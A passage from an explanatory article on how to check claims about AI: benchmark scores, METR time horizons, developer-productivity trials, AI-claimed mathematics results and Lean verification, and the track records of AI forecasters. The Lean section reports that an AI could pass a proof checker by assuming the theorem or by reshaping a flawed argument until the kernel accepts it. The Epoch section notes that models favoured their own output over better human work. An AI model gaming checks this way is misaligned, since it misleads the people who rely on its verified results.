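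The ranking may have changed because Meta had trained for the old tests and the new index relies more on secret material. But the new index also contains more difficult programming and science, and Full may be weaker at those. We can't tell from the change in the ranking which explanation is right.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Percentage scores on different tests are hard to relate to each other or to ordinary work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to solve this by measuring the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

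METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mainly in programming and research, and measures how long they take. According to a software engineer's review of the method on emptysqua.re, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2). The AI models then attempt the same tasks without a time limit.

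METR fits a curve to the results, because models succeed less often as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both from METR's data:

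| Model | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4 hours) | 49 minutes (21–105 minutes) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6 hours) | 66 minutes (32–132 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6 hours) | 70 minutes (27–170 minutes) |

People often misread the 12 hours, which is how long the tasks take a person, not how long Opus 4.6 works. The model may finish much sooner. If a company gave it 12-hour jobs without checking the results, it would fail half of them. For work that nobody will review, the 70 minutes is a better guide, though the model still fails one in five tasks of that length. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4 and the 80% horizon by only 1.4, so a headline about the 50% horizon makes the newer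 model look more dependable than it is.

The long-run trend is still steep. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since then. GPT-5's horizon at release was 137 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, which means it could complete tasks of roughly two hours about half the time. This weakens Altman's PhD comparison, because earning a PhD requires completing much longer tasks more reliably.

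METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough for the latest models. Most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR then introduced a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, but admits that even this contains relatively few tasks the latest models can't do (METR, 2026). When a model passes nearly every task, how far the curve extends depends on a handful of them, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 stretches from about five hours to more than 60.

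These figures don't cover the best models of late 2026. When Metavert read the data file on 6 October, METR had logged its last update on 8 May, four months before Astra's release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR has limited capacity and may measure a model late or not at all. The lack of a newer figure therefore doesn't show whether progress has slowed.

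### From tests to real work

A model may do well on all these measures and still be less useful than its scores suggest, because a test has to be easy to mark. In SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, models repair real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests check whether the repairs work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. FrontierCode's stricter rule for success addresses this problem, which is one reason its best score is only 46%.

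The other way to close the gap is to study people at work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker and colleagues, 2025). The programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with a Claude model.

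Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer than they would have without AI.

The error in the programmers' own estimates may be the study's most useful finding. They had no product to sell and had just done the work, yet they still got the direction of the effect wrong. When a chief executive reports that staff feel much faster with AI, the staff may be sincere, but their estimate may still be worthless as evidence of how fast they actually work.

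The slowdown applies to a narrow case. These programmers knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and they spent time checking and correcting suggestions, most of which they rejected. The estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% more time. Someone new to a project might have saved time with the same tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, and reported the results in a February 2026 update. Programmers from the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

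METR thinks these figures understate the benefit because some programmers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI half the time, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If a programmer has one task that AI can do in minutes and another where it hardly helps, and submits only the second, the trial will measure almost no benefit. METR therefore decided to change the design. The 19% slowdown is still a sound result about early 2025, but it is poor evidence about the agents of late 2026, which do much more of the work themselves.

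Epoch AI ran a test closer to a job trial. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. It published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met Epoch's standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

The two models score about the same on Epoch's own index of benchmarks. An employer choosing between them by that index would not have known that one was 17 points better at this work.

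Exams also rarely reveal the kinds of faults that Epoch found. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference should worry testers who use AI models as graders, though it matters less when the grader only compares a short answer with the correct one.

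Epoch, a research group with demanding readers, chose both the tasks and the standard. Another employer might have accepted some of the work that Epoch rejected, and two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. A model that produces 82% of what an employee would, in minutes, can also be very useful to someone who has time to fix the rest. But a leader who says that AI can replace such an employee is making a stronger claim, and Epoch's result is evidence against it for the models of November 2026.

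### Reading a published score

- **Model:** Which version, at which effort setting? Can customers use it, and at what price?
- **Tester:** Who ran the test and marked the answers? Did the company pay for the test or see the questions?
- **Edition:** Which version of the test, and on what date? Scores from different editions don't belong in the same comparison.
- **Conditions:** Which tools and harness did the model have, and how many attempts at each question?
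- **Selection:** How did the model do on tests that its maker didn't choose to publish?
- **Margin:** With this number of questions, could the lead be due to chance?
- **Relevance:** How closely do the tasks resemble the work in the claim, and who would catch a mistake?

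## How can a claimed AI discovery be checked?

Unlike a benchmark question, a claimed discovery has no answer key. When a company announces that its AI has solved an open problem, a checker has to find out whether the result is correct and new, and whether the AI did the work the company credits to it. A claim can be right on one point and badly wrong on another, as OpenAI found in October 2025.

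### Ten solutions that already existed

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than a thousand of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as solved or open. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

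Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Weil's claim could be refuted without finding a mistake in the mathematics, because other people had already worked out the solutions. Some critics then exaggerated in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them "as its own". But according to Bloom, GPT-5 had found references, and Weil had presented the solutions as new.

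The search itself was useful because Erdős's problems were scattered over more than 1,000 papers, and a mathematician can waste months on a question that someone settled decades ago. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a larger search in which a team led by Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini model to go through 700 problems marked as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

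Showing that a result is new is hard, even for people who are trying to be careful. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for Erdős Problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. In January, Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. A failed search can't rule out an earlier proof, but it becomes stronger evidence that the result is new as more specialists look.

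### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart is a good start. Each point away from the edge has four such neighbours, and each pair contains two points, so the grid has about 2*n* pairs.

A finer grid does better. There are 12 ways to reach a point at distance 5 by taking whole-number steps across and up, because 3² + 4² = 25 and 5² + 0² = 25, and each step can go in either direction. If we shrink the grid until five spacings make one unit, each point has 12 others at distance 1, for about 6*n* pairs. Distances with more such combinations do better still. Erdős showed that the best grids give about

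*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. As *n* grows, the fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, so that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below *n*^(1 + ε).

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model replaced the grid's whole numbers with a sequence of increasingly elaborate number systems, and used them to construct ever larger sets of points with at least *n*^(1 + ε) unit distances for one fixed ε. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that ε can be about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in their version of the proof. With ε that small, the extra factor *n*^ε doesn't reach 2 until *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. No computer could draw that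 many points and count the distances, so the claim has to be checked through its proof.

Two mathematicians at OpenAI, Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, checked the proof first, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). OpenAI then consulted outside experts, nine of whom published their own simplified proof with comments. OpenAI had approached these reviewers itself, but that matters less because they wrote out the argument, so other specialists could check it without trusting them or the company. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI also guided ChatGPT to produce a version that a computer could check.

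There was much less doubt that this result was new than there had been with Problem 333. Noga Alon, one of the nine, had heard Erdős mention the problem in many lectures and thinks that everyone in the field had worked on it at some point, so an earlier solution would have been famous. The methods were mostly known, and the discovery was that they worked on this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

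Alon and colleagues credit the model with producing the mathematics "in one shot", and write that people afterwards used Codex to improve the presentation. They also quote the model's reasoning that these number systems "deserve a closer look". Will Sawin, another of the nine, later found a simpler route through part of the proof. Their account and the quoted reasoning are fairly good evidence that the main idea came from the model, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the proof itself, because outsiders couldn't run the unreleased model on the problem again.

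Bloom was one of the nine reviewers, and seven months after correcting Weil, he judged the model's original proof "completely valid". Weil's mistake was a good reason to check OpenAI's next announcement, but anyone who had dismissed the announcement because of that mistake would have been wrong.

### What did OpenAI leave out of the headline number?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the papers concern 372 problems. They include partial progress as well as solutions, so the number of papers doesn't show how many problems the model solved.

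To judge how reliable the model is, we also need the *denominator*, the number of problems it tried. OpenAI disclosed that it was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The same release therefore supports several very different percentages:

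| What to count | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a solution or progress | 372 of about 4,000 | 9% |
| Problems fully solved | About 234 of about 4,000 | 6% |
| Full solutions among the problems OpenAI reported on | About 234 of 372 | 63% |
| Papers withdrawn within a day | 3 of 722 | 0.4% |

A 6% success rate on these open research problems is remarkable, but a mathematician who gives the model a similar problem should expect it to fail more than nine times in ten.

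Counting failed attempts also raises the thinking time per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time per result. Assuming each failed attempt took as long, 4,000 attempts would take 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for every problem with a result.

The three withdrawn papers are a poor measure of the error rate. A single sign error invalidated one paper, and the other two depended on it. The count also includes only errors that people noticed on the first day. Leech and colleagues found that another 14 papers had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level. Errors can also spread because some papers build on others. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions) relies on two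 others in the release.

There is less evidence about how much credit the model deserves here than for the unit distance problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the rest, readers have to trust the company that the prompts contained no hints.

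The release does answer one doubt about the May result, that the model may have found it by luck. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine reviewers, at first thought the model had proved Erdős right. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky. But he also bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away. Only 78 of the 372 results in October (21%) were counterexamples.

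A fairer way to measure success is to choose the problems before anyone knows which ones the AI can solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of this kind in September. Bloom selected its 68 significant problems, which were all still open in August, and each AI system has a fixed budget to prove or disprove them. A company can't quietly drop its failures, because the total number of problems is public.

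### What does a proof checker guarantee?

About 45% of the 722 papers came with code for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. In an ordinary paper, mathematicians skip steps that they expect readers to fill in, and a wrong sign can go unnoticed. In Lean, every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, basic assumptions (*axioms*) and theorems that Lean has already checked. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

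Reservoir, the catalogue of Lean software, describes a tool that checks an AI's proof against a person's statement of the theorem. The person puts the statement in one file, and the AI puts its proof in another. If the check succeeds, the proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only the axioms the person allowed, and has passed Lean's kernel. Without the limit on axioms, an AI could "prove" a theorem by assuming it.

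Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm because nobody can prove a false statement.

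A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is worse. If the translation required *a*, *b* and *c* to be whole numbers greater than 0 and less than 1, the statement would be trivially true, because no such numbers exist. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it, but that proof would not establish the original theorem.

This is harder to rule out in some subjects than in others. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. The formal statement takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's main library, so an expert can check it quickly. The company Axiom, by contrast, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions,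 and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones.

A more ordinary problem is that the code may prove something other than the paper's main result. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who sees only "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did. As of mid-November, mathematicians had not systematically reviewed the whole release, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

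The Lean proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An AI that translates a flawed argument into Lean may change it until the kernel accepts it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but readers can't conclude that the written argument works. This matters much more to mathematicians who want to reuse the argument than to someone who only wants to know whether the AI solved the problem.

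The checker is itself software and can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers dealt with errors in its kernel that could in principle have let a false proof through. As a result, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would have to get past several independently written programs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians used it to recheck an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner, who created con-leche, has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

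Some mathematicians want more than a formal check. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has checked, but considers this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. Most of us have to rely on some authority in mathematics anyway, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Lean's check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the code until Anthropic lent him a machine that could run it.

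None of this software checks whether a result is new or who thought of it. If someone translated Erdős's 1977 solution to Problem 333 into Lean, the kernel would accept it.

### Checking a discovery in the laboratory

Checking a claim about a new material requires evidence of what was actually made, whereas a mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. In the A-Lab, AI software plans the recipes, robots mix and heat the powders, and other software identifies the products from how they scatter X-rays.

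Other chemists had to go back through the X-ray data by hand. In an analysis published in March 2024, a group that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. About two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds. The software had predicted that different metal atoms would occupy separate, regular positions in the crystal, but in the known compounds they share the same positions at random. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns.

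In this case, the mistake about correctness caused the mistake about newness, because a known compound looks new if the software misidentifies it. The dispute also took experts months of work, and no program could settle it the way the kernel settles whether a proof follows the rules. Drug discoveries take even longer to check. A chemist can confirm within days that an AI-designed molecule has the intended structure, but only trials in patients, which usually take years, can show whether it treats the disease.

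## How should a speaker's track record be scored?

A claim that depends on drug trials can take years to test, but investors and voters usually have to decide much sooner whether to believe it. They can immediately check how the speaker's earlier predictions turned out. Admirers tend to remember the correct predictions and critics the wrong ones, so a fair check needs to score every prediction by the same rule.

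### Scoring a probability

For forecasts that come with a probability, the usual rule is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way, so anyone can get 0.25 without knowing anything about the subject. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts.

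The squaring rewards honesty. Suppose an executive privately thinks a product has a 70% chance of launching on time. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If she exaggerates and says 90%, her expected score rises to 0.25, no better than if she had said 50%.

The Brier score also avoids the common mistake of counting every unlikely event that didn't happen as a failed prediction. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions, including one by Shane Legg of DeepMind. Keenable admits that Legg gave probabilities and that it graded only the early end of his range. In 2011, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. If Keenable means the 2018 date, the prediction it counts as failed has a Brier score of 0.01, which is nearly perfect.

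### Calibration and biased samples

*Calibration* is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often they turn out right. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 90% likely, about 90% of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

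Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Suppose two people each make ten forecasts at 90%, but one is well calibrated and the other is overconfident and should have said 70%. The well-calibrated person still has a 7% chance of getting three or more wrong, and the overconfident one has a 15% chance of getting at least nine right. Few technology leaders have published even ten forecasts with probabilities, so nobody can say much about their calibration.

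A hand-picked sample is worse than a small one because adding cases doesn't fix it. Musk has six entries in Keenable's list, more than anyone else, but people who make many predictions will have more failures. The list leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't show what share of Musk's predictions failed.

Only two of the 44 predictions were too pessimistic, but this doesn't show that sceptics are more reliable than enthusiasts, because Keenable included a prediction only if its deadline had passed by 28 August 2026. Optimistic predictions fail when their deadlines pass, so they qualify immediately, but pessimistic ones can fail years earlier, and many that already have are left out. Suppose a sceptic said in 2020 that no AI would settle a famous Erdős problem before 2040. OpenAI's model proved that wrong in May 2026, but the prediction wouldn't qualify because its deadline is still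 14 years away.

A fairer method is to choose a period, collect every forecast the person made in it, and only then look up the outcomes.

### Scoring a date

Most leaders give a date without a probability. A checker can turn "probably" into a number such as 70%, but that number is the checker's guess. A second measure, *slippage*, needs only two predictions of the same event:

slippage = change in the predicted date ÷ time between the two predictions.

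A slippage of 0 means the predicted date hasn't moved. A slippage of 1 means the event always stays the same number of years away. A negative slippage means the predicted date has moved earlier.

An unbiased forecaster can have high slippage. If a die is rolled once a month until a six comes up, the chance of a six within four months is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, so "probably within four months" is a sensible forecast. After a year without a six, the sensible forecast is still four months, and the slippage is exactly 1. But someone who makes this forecast about many dice will be right about half the time. Slippage is much stronger evidence against a speaker who is hardly ever right, or who said "certainly" instead of "probably".

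### Musk on superhuman AI

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 Musk expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 he wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)". Marcus thinks Musk simply moved the date back.

Both quotations are genuine. Musk made the first forecast on 8 April 2024 in a live interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes the same sentence and credits the Financial Times. The second comes from a post on X dated 31 August 2026, which Marcus reproduces. Musk was replying to Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything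 Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End*. The article's summary weakens Musk's "anything" to "nearly all" digital work.

The predicted date moved by 24 months in just under 29 months, a slippage of about 0.83. This figure is imprecise, partly because Musk gave Tangen a second answer. Asked about AGI, which he defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, he said "probably next year, within two years", according to BusinessLIVE (2024). Counting from the end of that two-year window, April 2026, lowers the slippage to about 0.72.

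The two claims also differ. An AI could reason better than any person and still edit films worse than a professional editor. If the August 2026 claim is harder to fulfil, part of the 24 months reflects that added difficulty rather than a delay.

The 2024 forecast was wrong under most interpretations. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, still failed about half of METR's tasks that take a skilled person six hours. If Musk's "probably" meant 70%, his Brier score for this forecast is 0.49.

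A longer list of Musk's dates makes the pattern less simple:

| Musk spoke in | What AI would do | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Outperform people at everything | 2030 to 2040 |
| 2020 | Be "vastly smarter" than people | By 2025 |
| 2023 | Reach "full" AGI | 2029 |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one person | Around the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any person | Perhaps 2026, 2027 at the latest |
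| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Beat "all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Marcus says the predicted date keeps getting later, while Mehta, in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, says the timeline keeps shrinking. Each is right about part of the list. The predicted date moved about four years earlier between 2023 and April 2024, and has moved later since then, although Mehta presents the January 2026 forecast as another move earlier.

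Marcus accuses Musk of making such forecasts to raise Tesla's share price. Morris notes that when Musk brought his date forward in 2024, he was trying to persuade investors to put billions of dollars into xAI. The timing fits the suspicion that raising money makes leaders' forecasts bolder, but this is only one case. Chip supplies were also improving, which Musk gave as his reason for the earlier date.

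The change between January and September 2026 counts against Musk more than the slippage since 2024. In January he told Fink that AI would be smarter than any human "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Eight months later, his latest date was 2028. He had ruled out that date in January, which he would not have done by saying "probably 2027".

### Musk on self-driving cars

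Musk's predictions about self-driving cars are easier to score, because it is usually clear whether a car has a driver. Longterm Wiki's *Elon Musk* lists a dozen of them, mostly from news reports and company events. The table includes six of these and one from Musk's conversation with Fink.

| Musk spoke in | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 |
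| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| February 2018 | A coast-to-coast drive in three to six months | August 2018 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 |
| December 2020 | Cars that can drive themselves anywhere | End of 2021 |
| October 2024 | Driving without supervision in Texas and California | End of 2025 |
| January 2026 | Robotaxis "very, very widespread" in the US | End of 2026 |

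Over the 106 months between December 2015 and October 2024, the predicted date for a car that needs no supervision moved 96 months later, a slippage of 0.91. The two statements about a coast-to-coast drive give a slippage of only about 0.5, although Tesla missed both dates. Low slippage therefore indicates accuracy only if the event eventually happens on time.

In December 2020 Musk said he was "100% confident" about the following year. A 100% forecast that turns out to be wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

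Tesla now runs driverless taxis. The service started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Austin fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously. By early December the whole fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. That is about 0.13% of the million that Musk promised for 2020. It is also far more than the 32 or so that Longterm Wiki counted in Austin in January, so critics who still quote that figure are badly out of date.

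Alphabet's Waymo operates on a much larger scale than Tesla. In September it opened its service to the public in three more cities, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October Musk wrote that the race between the two companies "was never a real contest". Tesla's driverless cars had covered 438,000 miles in Austin in one week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo, but Waymo's figure was a weekly average from the spring (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Across the country, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in that period, seven times as many as Tesla in its best week.

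Miles are an imperfect measure because Waymo's cars in California carry no passenger for nearly half of them. Waymo still completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides there in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Musk forecast that Tesla's robotaxi service would be "very, very widespread" by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, most of the robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, so the forecast will probably turn out wrong. But he was right that cars would become able to drive themselves, and someone who had concluded from his missed deadlines that driverless taxis would never work would have made a bigger mistake than he did.

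### Altman and Legg

Altman has made fewer dated forecasts than Musk and has a better record. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he wrote that within five years "computer programs that can think" would read legal documents and give medical advice. People were using chatbots for both well before that period ended in March 2026, though whether the programs "think" could be disputed. Altman expected AI to make new scientific discoveries only in the decades after 2031. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, so that forecast was too cautious.

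Altman corrected this in June 2025, when his essay *The Gentle Singularity* said that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". This forecast has a year and a rough probability. The unit distance result is enough to show that it came true, because specialists had worked on the problem for 80 years without finding the counterexample. If "likely" meant 70%, Altman scores 0.09.

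Altman's vaguer statements are harder to score. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year, which can't be proved wrong whether or not they did. In September 2024 he thought superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", and 3,000 days would end in late 2032. Two years later, in an interview that Marcus ridicules, he said he hadn't expected a short-term path to superintelligence a year earlier, but "now I think it may happen". We can't calculate his slippage without a new date, but it is negative because his forecast moved earlier. Altman also told listeners that he had changed his mind, which Musk didn't do in his post to Rauch.

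Marcus's criticism of that interview is inaccurate. He writes that Altman said GPT-5 "could do anything a PhD could", but Altman said that using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert.

Legg has been unusually consistent. In a 2023 interview he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, as he had in 2011, so his slippage over 12 years was 0. Consistency does not make him right, and a single forecast of 50% will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by 2028. But he has kept to a date he chose when most people in the field thought AGI was much further away.

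### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. His remark combines a forecast about capability with advice that depends on a forecast about jobs, and the two need separate scores.

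The five-year forecast about capability failed. By 2021, AI had matched specialists in studies of narrow tasks, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms, but no system could interpret the full range of scans that a radiologist sees. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam* compared AI models with doctors on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, and GPT-5, the best of the models, got 30%. Hinton's ten years ended in November 2026. Much stronger models had come out by then, so the 2025 test doesn't show whether he was right about the later date.

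Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and were struggling to fill radiologist vacancies. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their results.

The advice might have been bad even if AI had been better. Radiologists also carry out procedures and discuss cases with other doctors, and doctors may order more scans if interpreting them becomes cheaper. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but a student choosing a career in 2016 needed to know when the change would come and how it would affect jobs.

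### The sceptics

In 2024, the day after Musk's interview with Tangen, Marcus offered in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* to bet that Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 would fail. Marcus had proposed $1 million, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million. Musk never accepted, and Marcus would have won. But the bet was fairly easy to win, because Marcus only had to doubt one very early date. Offering even odds also shows only that he thought his chances were better than 50%.

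Marcus's longer-range forecasts look weaker. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk's earlier view that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus listed five things that he thought AI still wouldn't be able to do in 2029. One was to work as a competent cook in any kitchen, which still looks like a good choice. Another was to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. AI now translates proofs this way on a large scale, as the Lean code in OpenAI's October release and Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem show. Marcus can still argue that AI can't do this for arbitrary proofs, but his prediction is close to failing three years before the deadline.

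Translating proofs is also among the ten challenges that Marcus set with Brundage for the end of 2027. On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That verdict requires a strict reading of every task, and Marcus has bet on the outcome. People who bet on a forecast shouldn't score it, whichever side they are on.

The same problem affects Marcus's predictions for 2024. The person who set up a prediction market on his forecasts for 2029, which Mantic reproduces, calls his scoring of the earlier ones "somewhat debatable". Marcus predicted that 2024 would bring no massive advance, meaning either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. The second option makes the prediction hard to prove wrong, because every new model disappoints somebody.

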